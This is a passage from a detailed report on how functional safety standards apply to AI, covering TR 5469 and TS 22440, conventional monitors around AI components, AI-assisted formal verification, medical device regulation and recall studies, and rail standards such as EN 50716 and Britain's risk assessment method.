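The other axis is the technology class. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters they set by hand. Class II needs additional methods that already exist. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. A single product can contain more than one class. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

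At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning in service. At levels A1 to C, learning has to stop before the system goes into use. Class I components at these levels can follow existing standards. Class II components also need extra measures, including the questions about data, tests in simulators and on real equipment, and monitoring in service. TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III components at these levels.

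The distinction between Class II and Class III matters a great deal, but TR 5469 sets no threshold for it. The developer has to argue that the extra measures reduce the risk enough, and two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same network.

The usage levels are also open to argument. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) applied them to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4%, and a conventional emergency shutdown triggers automatically at that concentration. Their AI estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, whereas a physics simulation takes hours. This lets operators act before the shutdown triggers. They put the AI at level D because the shutdown works independently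 of it.

Level C seems a better fit, because the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer and TR 5469's own example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. At level C the models would need the extra measures and could not learn in service. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. Because no public data exist for the space around a ship's tank, the researchers trained and tested the models on hydrogen releases in an open-ended rectangular channel. The design is reassuring mainly because none of this disables the shutdown.

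### A conventional monitor around the AI

The hydrogen system is one version of a design engineers often propose when they cannot prove an AI component is reliable. The AI recommends an action or controls the equipment in normal conditions. If the outcome nears a dangerous limit, a simple conventional monitor restricts the AI's command, switches to a backup controller or shuts the equipment down. The safety case then depends on the monitor, which is simple enough for the methods of IEC 61508. TR 5469 calls the variant that holds the AI's commands within set limits a "safety cage".

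The AI's behaviour still affects safety because it can change how often the shutdown is needed. The vessel's shutdown may fail once in 200 demands, and the hazard analysis assumed one demand every five years, which gives one burst in 1,000 years. If an AI optimiser runs the vessel closer to its limits and triggers the shutdown every two years, the rate rises to one burst in 400 years, even though the shutdown itself is unchanged. At one demand a month, the scale for rare use no longer applies, and the team has to reassess the shutdown against the hourly scale. Process plants usually have several independent barriers, called layers of protection, and the same multiplication applies to each.

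The main weakness of the design is that someone must be able to specify the safe limits. This is easy for a vessel with a known bursting pressure, but the monitor still has to act early because pressure may continue to rise for some seconds after the valve starts to close. TR 5469 points to techniques from control theory that calculate the conditions from which a system can still reach safety in time. These calculations tend to be cautious, and if the limits are too tight, the AI does what the limiter would have done anyway and the operator gains little from it.

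For the lift camera, there may be no such limit to specify. The output "no hand" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the monitor would need its own way of detecting hands to catch an error. A light curtain, which is a row of beams across the doorway, could do this. But if the light curtain is reliable enough to catch the camera's errors, the passengers' safety depends on the light curtain, and the camera is a convenience. A monitor works best when a domain engineer can define the danger using a few measurable quantities, but AI is often most attractive for tasks where this is impossible.

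TR 5469 discusses other, weaker checks for such cases. A detector can look for inputs unlike the training data, but simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to find all the gaps in that data, and neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Several models can vote, which helps if their errors differ. Models trained on the same pictures may well miss the same glove, so TR 5469 suggests using different teams, data, labelling rules and sensors. A person can supervise the system, but people also make mistakes. In TR 5469's example, a driver who doesn't know the road is icy takes over from an automated car because he doesn't understand why it is being cautious.

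### From a report to requirements: TS 22440

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. The certification company Nemko points out that no firm can be certified as complying with it, and Flehmig and colleagues criticize it for leaving gaps without recommendations. ISO and IEC are now preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. It began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which the committee replaced with three parts on 6 May 2024.

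Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain the requirements. According to DIN's project record, *Artificial intelligence*, they cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and engineers are to apply them together with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 gives worked examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development, so it has yet to be balloted and published.

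Requirements would give assessors something to check. At present, a supplier with a Class II model has to devise its own argument and persuade an assessor to accept it, and a customer who writes TR 5469 into a contract imposes very few obligations that the supplier could breach. With Part 1, the customer could demand compliance and a certifier could refuse certification. The committee will also have to decide questions that a report can leave open, such as how much evidence is enough at each SIL. It cannot require a method that doesn't exist, so it may have to either prohibit Class III models or leave them unaddressed.

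TS 22440 would have a modest legal effect. It would be voluntary, and firms that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless it also became a harmonised standard. Firms are to use it alongside standards such as IEC 61508, so the old row on AI in IEC 61508 probably stays in force until the responsible committee changes it.

Who drafts the standard may matter as much as the text. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety. AI specialists and safety engineers therefore have to agree on the wording, which is slow but likely to expose misunderstandings like the one over "validation".

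### AI that proves conventional software correct

AI can also help to build safety systems without being part of them, which TR 5469 places at levels B1 and B2. A notable recent example is help with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. IEC 61508 already lists formal proof as a method and recommends it most strongly at SIL 4. Because of the cost, few firms have used it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

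The cost of formal verification is falling fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the compiled programs would not crash on any input up to a set size. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published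 specification.

An engineer can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program, itself verified, checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI has to try again. This is the monitor design in its most favourable setting, because the rules of logic give the checker an exact limit to enforce.

The proofs cover only what the specifications contain. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The seL4 proof went further by showing that the kernel meets its specification, whereas a program that never crashes may still close a valve at the wrong pressure. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck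 has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their point is hard to dispute.

It also limits what formal proof can do for learned components. Researchers can prove for some neural networks that a small change to an image will not alter the answer, though TR 5469 noted in 2024 that such guarantees were difficult to extend to large networks. They cannot prove that a camera recognises every hand until somebody defines a hand in terms of pixels. Proof will help sooner with the conventional software that monitors the AI. A maker of shutdown systems could soon afford a proof that its software always orders the valve to close at 12 bar, but would still need an engineer who knows the vessel to confirm that 12 bar is the right limit.

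## Medical devices

The medical device industry has the most developed AI rules of its own, and its regulators have gained experience from many products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 1,059 of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. One common type of product examines CT scans of the head and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the new order changes how long patients wait.

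### From a false result to a harmed patient

Device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, which requires them to trace how a hazard could lead to harm. For the CT software, the hazard is a false negative, in which the model misses bleeding that the scan shows. This creates a hazardous situation if the patient waits in the ordinary queue while flagged patients go ahead. The harm is the brain damage that the delay causes.

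Suppose the model misses one bleed in 20, one in five missed patients waits dangerously long, and one in ten of those suffers lasting damage. Multiplying these rates gives one harmed patient for every 1,000 with a bleed. Better training might halve the miss rate. A hospital rule that a radiologist must read every head scan within half an hour might cut the share of missed patients who wait dangerously long from one in five to one in 50, which would reduce the risk tenfold without changing the model.

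The maker doesn't run the hospital, though, and has to try controls in a set order. It first makes the design safer, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and relies on instructions only for the risks that remain. The half-hour rule would be an instruction, which a busy hospital may ignore. The maker could turn it into a protective measure by having the software sound an alarm when any head scan has gone unread for 30 minutes. The engineer checks that the alarm works and creates no new hazard, since staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. The risk left after all the controls is called the residual risk.

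ISO 14971 has no equivalent of the SIL table and sets no limit on residual risk. The manufacturer's top management writes the policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the manufacturer must show that the benefits to patients outweigh the residual risk. A fixed limit would suit medicine badly because many useful treatments are dangerous, but this arrangement leaves the manufacturer a great deal of discretion. After the sale, the manufacturer must collect information from the field and correct its risk estimates.

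### The code around the model

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how makers develop and maintain device software. It sorts software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could contribute to: Class A for no injury, Class B for an injury that is not serious, and Class C for death or serious injury. The CT software would probably start in Class C. In every class, the team plans the work, writes down the requirements and tests the finished software against them. Class B adds an architecture and checks on individual units of code, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit. After release, the team has to investigate problem reports, control versions and repeat the steps that a change affects.

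When engineers assign a software safety class under IEC 62304, they assume that the software will fail, because nobody can credibly estimate how often a programming error will cause trouble. This assumption fits trained models poorly. Tests can measure a model's error rate, at least for patients like those in the test, and the model makes errors even when its code is correct. IEC 62304 is most useful for the code around the model, such as the routine that converts a scanner's raw values to the scale the model expects. A mistake there could spoil every result, and the standard's reviews and tests are good at finding such mistakes, but they won't show why the model misses small bleeds.

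### The AI supplement and its international successor

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published a report, TIR34971, that keeps the ISO 14971 process and helps engineers apply it to machine learning models. Greenlight Guru, which sells quality management software to device makers, dates the report to March 2023. BSI published the British version as BS AAMI 34971.

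ISO (2026) published the international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June. Its final draft credits the AAMI report and likewise adds no requirements to ISO 14971. It explains bias, gives examples of hazards and provides questions for finding more. It also covers overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and performs poorly on new data, sometimes because it has learned from irrelevant features. If most of the training scans with bleeding came from the scanner in an emergency department, the CT model might learn to recognise that scanner. A device engineer used to worn parts and programming errors could easily overlook this problem.

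Under the specification, the maker should also set the model's pass marks before development starts, because a team that has already seen the test results may choose marks that its model can meet. An annex discusses the level of autonomy of devices that act with some independence, such as pumps that set insulin doses.

ISO recommends that a mixed team look for hazards, including people who understand machine learning practice, computing platforms and security, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. Between them they should know "what the data actually mean in clinical practice". In the CT example, a data scientist could spot the scanner problem, but a radiologist would probably have to point out that some of the "bleeds" in the training labels were old and needed no urgent treatment.

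The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, which is a large gap. Such devices are already on sale. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that *Prof Valmed*, a decision-support tool that searches medical guidelines with a version of ChatGPT, received its CE mark in 2025. Its maker must still follow the device regulations but cannot use the new specification to address invented answers. The specification is also only guidance, and under EU device law the presumption of conformity attaches to the European edition of ISO 14971.

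### The regulators' ten principles

Regulators have written their own, shorter advice. The American, Canadian and British agencies issued principles for good machine learning practice in October 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which also includes the EU and Japan, published a revised set of ten principles in January 2025.

Some of the principles would be familiar to anyone who trains models. Training and test data must be independent, so the same patient's scans should not appear in both. The choice of model should suit the available data, and makers should monitor the model after release. Other principles draw more on medicine. Clinical evaluation should use data that represent the intended patients, and the reference standard, meaning the answers used to score the model, should suit the purpose. For small bleeds, agreement among three radiologists is a better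 reference than one radiologist's hurried reading.

Makers should assess the performance of the human and the AI together, and this is the principle that AI specialists are most likely to miss. A radiologist who comes to trust the queue may read unflagged scans less carefully, so accurate software could still make care worse. Testing the model on stored scans would not reveal this.

The principles contain no pass marks or test methods, so an assessor can't certify a product against them. Their main practical value is that a maker can prepare similar evidence for several regulators.

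### A change control plan, step by step

A maker that retrains its model has the same difficulty as the lift maker, because the regulator approved the old version. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker get specified future changes approved in advance. The agency proposed a framework for such changes in April 2019 (Ketryx, *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices*), and Congress gave the plans a statutory basis in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all the main routes to the American market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

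A plan has three parts, and an invented one for the CT software shows how they work together.

The first part describes the permitted changes. The maker might list retraining the model on new scans so that it detects more small bleeds, and accepting scans from a second brand of scanner. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague for a reviewer to judge. Detecting blocked arteries as well as bleeds would give the device a new purpose, so the maker leaves that out and would have to apply separately to add it.

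The second part is the modification protocol, which specifies how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Here the protocol requires 300 new scans with confirmed bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version may miss at most 21 of them. A model with a true miss rate of one in ten would pass less than 5% of the time, so a pass shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The protocol also sets a limit on false alarms and separate pass marks for each brand of scanner, so that good results on one brand can't hide poor results on the other.

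It should also limit the number of attempts. If the maker trained 20 versions that each missed one bleed in ten and tested each on fresh scans, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed by luck.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others. A model that detects more bleeds will probably raise more false alarms, and each false alarm pushes another patient down the queue. Training on the second brand of scanner might make the model worse on the first. For each risk, the maker identifies the test in the protocol that should catch it.

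The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Suppose that two years later the maker retrains the model, and the new version misses 14 bleeds and meets all the other limits. The maker records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version without another application. If the new version had missed 25, the maker could not have released it under the plan, and could not have raised the limit to 25 either, because that would change the plan. Jha points out in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside the plan still need FDA review.

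The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. This suits machine learning well because developers must commit to tests before seeing the results. The weakness is that the FDA approves a procedure and never examines the later models. A test set that represented American hospitals when the FDA approved the plan may no longer represent them once they replace their scanners.

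The EU is moving in the same direction. Under the AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, at least for systems that continue to learn in use. EU regulators expect to use guidance that the IMDRF is preparing as the basis for their own advice on change plans.

### What the recall studies show

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective study, which would follow new patients as clinicians use the device. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether devices with less clinical evidence are recalled more often. In November 2024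 they matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall records, and used its public summaries to group the devices by whether the maker had reported a clinical validation.

Of the devices studied, 60 (6.3%) were recalled. They had 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

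These results do not show that validation prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. These companies may instead sell more units and so have more customers to notice faults, and the analysis did not adjust for sales. It also relied on public summaries, so a maker that ran a good study without reporting it would count as having none.

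A later study makes the link look weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
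| Study information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The raw figures suggest that devices without a study are three times as likely to face a recall. But hardware makes an even bigger difference, and Lee and colleagues had not adjusted for it. Once Ren and colleagues took hardware and other features into account, missing study information raised the rate of recall by an estimated 39%, with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. They describe this as an increased risk because they set a low threshold, an 80% probability of any increase. However, their statistical model shrinks weak effects to avoid false findings among more than 30 variables, so the true effect may be larger. Together, the two studies provide modest evidence that clinical testing identifies bad devices before sale.

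Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of usage problems, such as staff using the software in ways the maker had not expected. This supports the regulators' advice to test the human and the AI together.

The search also suggests that reporting after sale misses a lot. The researchers searched by product and company name and found 22 of the 43 recalled devices in neither database. Some of these may be matching errors, but a warning system that has no record of about half the recalled devices is not working well.

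Recalls are a poor measure of whether a device helps patients, because a CT model could work exactly as its maker promised without improving their outcomes. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that only 8% of the studies behind the 903 devices were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. According to the paper on 1,357 devices, only three have been tested on patient outcomes. The AI Act would not fill this gap in evidence by itself, because Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, not evidence that patients benefit. The EU's device regulations do require clinical evidence.

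### One device under two EU laws

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most devices, and a related regulation covers laboratory tests. A 2026 proposal to move both to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I failed, so the Act will apply directly to AI devices. Device regulators in the member states coordinate through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The group and the EU's AI Board explained how the device regulations overlap with the Act in a joint document, MDCG 2025-6, which is not legally binding (MDCG, 2025).

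According to the document, the device regulations cover software risks but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so the AI Act's requirements apply alongside theirs. Devices count as high-risk AI if they need a notified body, as do those in Classes IIa, IIb and III and some in Class I, such as sterile ones. A device that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's exemption is not high-risk. A hospital could therefore build its own CT model and avoid requirements that a company selling an identical model would have to meet.

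Like lift makers, device makers can combine most of the paperwork for the two laws. The notified body follows the MDR's procedures, including its sampling rules. For Class IIa and IIb devices, it only has to examine the files of representative products before issuing a certificate. A company with several similar AI products may therefore sell some whose AI documents no outside assessor has read.

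Some provisions of the AI Act need adapting to medicine. A stop button normally improves human oversight, but MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a person intervene at a critical point if that would leave the patient at risk. Device makers also cannot meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, as other manufacturers can, because that law excludes medical devices.

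The word "risk" is the most likely to cause confusion. Both laws define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but they count different things as harm. Device law deals with health and safety, and a maker can justify a risk by its benefit to patients. The AI Act also counts harm to fundamental rights. Suppose the CT model misses 4% of bleeds in men and 6% in women, and the maker's policy allows up to 8%. A device engineer might accept both figures, since women are still better off with the software. Under the AI Act, the maker must also consider whether the difference amounts to discrimination, and a benefit to the average patient does not settle that question. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, argue that bias and opaque decisions do not fit traditional frameworks for safety and effectiveness. This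 slightly overstates the contrast, because if the model misses more bleeds in women, they suffer physical harm, which ISO 14971 covers.

General AI standards add a third meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include business objectives such as sales targets. The new medical specification warns about the difference. A company that copies entries from its corporate AI risk register into its ISO 14971 file will mix dangers to patients with dangers to the business.

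### Deep learning that inspects heart valves

The overlap extends to factories. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines deep learning that looks for defects in Class III devices, such as stents, pacemakers and heart valves. People do most of this inspection by eye, because conventional image software needs an exact definition of every defect.

Device makers already approve inspection systems using the calculation that gave about 300 demands for SIL 2. The exact number of defective units that a system must catch without a miss is ln(1 − C)/ln(R), rounded up, where C is the confidence and R is the proportion of defects caught. For a high-risk inspection, C is typically 95% and R is 99%, which gives 299 units. Makers can continue to use this method under the AI Act.

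Real defects can be too rare to collect enough for a test. If a factory makes 100,000 valves a year and one in 10,000 has a hairline crack, it will take about 30 years to collect 299 cracked valves. Accepted practice allows artificial defects when real ones are unavailable, which is reasonable for conventional software because engineers know which feature it measures. A trained model might learn to recognise the marks of the tool that made the artificial cracks, and would then pass the test but miss real cracks. The AI Act's requirement for representative data is aimed at this problem, but it doesn't make real defects any easier to collect.

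Zanon Diaz and colleagues identify several other new burdens:

- Makers already keep validation records for as long as patients may live, sometimes over 70 years, but not the raw training images. Storing those could cost too much for a manufacturer with thousands of inspection points.
- Makers rarely recheck a pass-or-fail inspection unless defects appear. Under the AI Act they would have to monitor even a model that never changes, because a new lamp above the production line could alter its pictures.
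- Draft and published standards recommend tools that show which part of an image influenced the model, but nobody has specified how to validate those tools.

The list is probably too long, because some of the items come from ISO and IEC standards that remain voluntary.

It is also unclear whether the Act's high-risk requirements cover factory inspection. Zanon Diaz and colleagues infer that they do, because a missed defect could injure a patient. Chakraborty and Setty extend the argument to software that predicts when the inspection camera will need maintenance. The Digital Omnibus has since excluded systems used solely for quality control, unless their failure would endanger health, as missing a crack in a heart valve clearly would. But Article 6(1) concerns safety components of the device, and the inspection camera stays in the factory, so a court might well find that it is not a component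 of the valve.

### Who will assess the AI

The joint regime depends on notified bodies that can assess both the device and the AI. At a 2025 conference in Brussels, a Philips manager said that only 20 of the 44 members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, were interested in designation under the AI Act, according to *Euro Convergence*, a report by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. The figure measures interest rather than applications, but it worried manufacturers, who want to use one notified body for both laws. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB warned in October 2025 that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act.

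Newer figures cast some doubt on the shortage. Team-NB (2026) surveyed 41 notified bodies and found that the number of assessment staff had fallen by 8% in 2025, to about 3,360 full-time posts. The bodies had laid people off and said they now had too many staff. Applications for AI devices under the MDR had halved to 86, although the bodies issued 175 certificates for such devices, 40% more than the year before. Team-NB attributes the general drop in work to manufacturers waiting for legislators to finish revising the device regulations.

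Notified bodies lack AI expertise and the legal authority to use it under the AI Act. BSI, itself a notified body, pointed out that national authorities checked that these bodies' staff could assess medical devices but never checked their competence in AI-specific risks. A BSI manager told the Brussels conference that "everyone is struggling" to hire data scientists and machine learning experts, who are expensive. TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, has been hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices.

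Team-NB expects that authorities may not be able to start designating notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess the devices before the requirements apply on 2 August 2028. The association has an interest in lighter procedures and has asked for compensation for its members' costs. But its timetable is plausible, and training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months. If manufacturers resume their applications once the revised device regulations are settled, much of the postponed work could reach the notified bodies while they are still waiting for designation.

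## Rail

Rail engineers have been far more reluctant than medical device makers to let machine learning perform safety functions. Their software standard advises against it at every safety integrity level, and in April 2026 the responsible committee proposed keeping that advice. Railways still want AI to inspect trains and eventually to drive them, so projects that use it have had to make their own arguments that it is safe.

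### Three standards for one signal

A signal must not turn green while a train is standing on the track ahead. European rail engineers use three CENELEC standards to ensure this. EN 50126 covers the system as a whole. Engineers use it to identify hazards, decide how far to reduce each risk and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which for this signal would normally be SIL 4. EN 50129 covers the signal's electronics, including the hardware, and specifies the safety case that the supplier must present before a railway accepts the equipment. EN 50716 covers the software and sets requirements for writing, testing, assessing and maintaining the code, based on the SIL already assigned.

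CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129, states that the three standards together are the signalling equivalent of IEC 61508, so a supplier that complies with them need not also show compliance with IEC 61508. Its main changes concern cybersecurity, support tools and testing, not AI.

EN 50716, dated November 2023, replaced separate standards for signalling and on-board software, which member countries had to withdraw by 30 October 2026. The Commission has cited it under the rail interoperability directive, so following it gives a supplier a presumption of conformity. Its advice on AI therefore matters more to a rail supplier than anything in TR 5469, which has no such status.

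### Advice against AI at every SIL

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, rates development methods at five levels: the four SILs and, below them, Basic Integrity, for software that needs less assurance than SIL 1. Table A.3 of the standard, on software architecture, includes these ratings:

| Method | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined interfaces | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
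| Defensive programming | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

As in IEC 61508, a developer may still use a method that is "not recommended" if it records its reasons in the quality assurance plan and the assessor accepts them. If the developer uses one of EN 50716's approved combinations of methods, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied the methods correctly. The standard does not specify what would count as a good reason for using machine learning, so an AI developer cannot know in advance what will satisfy the assessor.

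EN 50716 is stricter than IEC 61508 because it names machine learning and extends the advice to SIL 1. It gives every method the same rating at SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the committee could not relax its advice for SIL 1 alone without breaking that pattern.

An annex gives the reasons, most of which also appear in TR 5469: the training data may be incomplete, nobody can analyse the trained software or easily confirm that it has learned the right function, and tiny changes to an image can alter the output. The committee is not confident that existing techniques, or any now in development, can solve these problems.

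The 2023 annex also stated that only industries without rigorous software verification had adopted AI. This claim was hard to reconcile with the hundreds of AI medical devices already on sale, and the committee's draft amendment removes the sentence.

### The 2026 amendment

CENELEC's draft amendment prA1, *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance but no new technical requirements, and it leaves the ratings for AI unchanged. Its most useful change is to clarify that Table A.3 applies to software that runs in the train or the signal, and not directly to the tools engineers use to produce it. The new guidance covers generative AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which reproduces most of the draft, includes examples such as generating code from a specification in ordinary language and test cases from a list of requirements.

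The draft warns that cloud-based tools may change or disappear. A train can run for more than 30 years, so an engineer correcting its software in 2050 may need the tool that helped write it. The draft suggests keeping local copies and recording the versions of models and data. A firm can do this with a model it can download, but would struggle to do so with one that runs only on the vendor's servers.

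The clarification could matter most for formal verification. EN 50716 already highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and AI is making such proofs much less work to produce. A supplier can now use AI to write a proof about signalling software without worrying that Table A.3 advises against it.

In its proposal, reproduced in BSI's *Railway Applications*, the committee explains why it went no further. It considers AI standards for safety-critical uses such as rail to be at an early stage, and says the lack of "mature and widely accepted standards" for verifying AI makes less restrictive rules difficult. The public enquiry closed on 26 June 2026. No result had appeared by mid-November, when a standards catalogue still listed CENELEC's amendment as in development. iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

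This caution is sound for signals, because conventional software already controls them at SIL 4 and one wrong green light could kill many people. It is less convincing for tasks that conventional software does badly, such as spotting a person on the track, where the alternative to AI is a driver who also makes mistakes. The committee is waiting for good practice to emerge, but that requires projects that assessors have accepted, and few firms will pay for one without knowing what the assessor will want. The committee could have helped without adding any requirements, as ISO did for medical devices with ISO/TS 24971-2.

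EN 50716 still allows suppliers one argument for using AI. If a sound safety bag (the conventional monitor described earlier) is in place, a supplier could argue that the AI needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which the standard does not advise against AI. This could work for AI that chooses a train's speed, because a monitor can enforce a speed limit, but it would not work for AI that looks for people, just as it does not work for the lift camera.

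### How Britain judges a change

Britain relies on a procedure that applies to any technology, the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment. It is set out in EU Regulation No 402/2013, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. A company that wants to change the railway first decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers the consequences of failure, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor or reverse it. AI will often count as novel and complex.

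For a significant change, the company defines the system and records its hazards in a log. Unless a risk is too small to matter, the company must show that it is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the work.

The method assumes that the company can identify the hazards, which is difficult for a team that has never used AI. RSSB, the industry's standards company, has produced an AI Change Toolkit to help. RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* explains that the toolkit has one set of questions to help users define the change and another to help them assess it using the Common Safety Method's criteria for significance. The answers lead to specific guidance. The toolkit began as a proof of concept, and RSSB is still refining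 the questions and writing the guidance. RSSB has also developed principles for designing AI around the people who work with it, which *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents as a way to reduce the risk that AI makes railway staff perform worse.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has decided not to write rules for AI. Three government ministers asked ORR in January 2026 to explain how it would enable safe AI, and it replied in May with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). "Our role is not to regulate AI itself", the plan states. ORR will apply existing law to whatever technology a railway uses. GBRX, the strategic technology body for Britain's railway, similarly argues in its own industry action plan that AI does not need wholly new methods of assurance. GBRX is also supporting trials in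 areas such as timetabling and the management of tracks and other assets. ORR will use these trials to find out where its rules get in the way.

This approach avoids a second set of rules and leaves the railway company responsible for its whole operation. But it depends heavily on guidance, and ORR's review of the main rail safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew what guidance and standards already existed. ORR set itself deadlines of September 2026 for a Digital Safety Strategy and December for updated guidance on how the safety regulations and the Common Safety Method apply to AI. Until companies have that guidance, knowing that existing law applies gives an engineer little help in judging how much evidence is enough.

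ORR also plans to study how AI could speed up the authorisation of new trains and infrastructure. Applicants might use AI to generate evidence of compliance, assessment bodies might use it to evaluate that evidence, and ORR might use it to review the application. If all three relied on similar models, they might overlook the same error, so their checks would be less independent.

### From a torn cable to a safety argument

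A German project shows how much work the Common Safety Method leaves to engineers. Staff at DB Fernverkehr, which runs Germany's long-distance trains, inspect high-speed trains by eye after they have run a set distance. The company's ARGO project aims to automate part of this inspection with a robot that drives under the train and photographs it. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2025) describes the safety argument the company is building.

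Most inspection pictures show nothing wrong, so the team could not realistically collect enough pictures of defects to train a model. It is considering anomaly detection, in which a model learns what a normal part looks like and scores each new picture by how far it departs from that. In one example, a torn electrical connection received a high score. A train could return to service with a defect if the model gives that defect a low score.

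The team first looked for a code of practice, but the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 was too general. EN 50716 does not cover workshop equipment, but DB's safety department applied it by analogy, reasoning that the robot acts like a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. The supplier must therefore follow EN 50716 for the conventional software, and an independent assessor checks compliance. For the model, a research institute reviewed rulebooks from the car, medical, aviation and rail industries and found none that covered the whole task.

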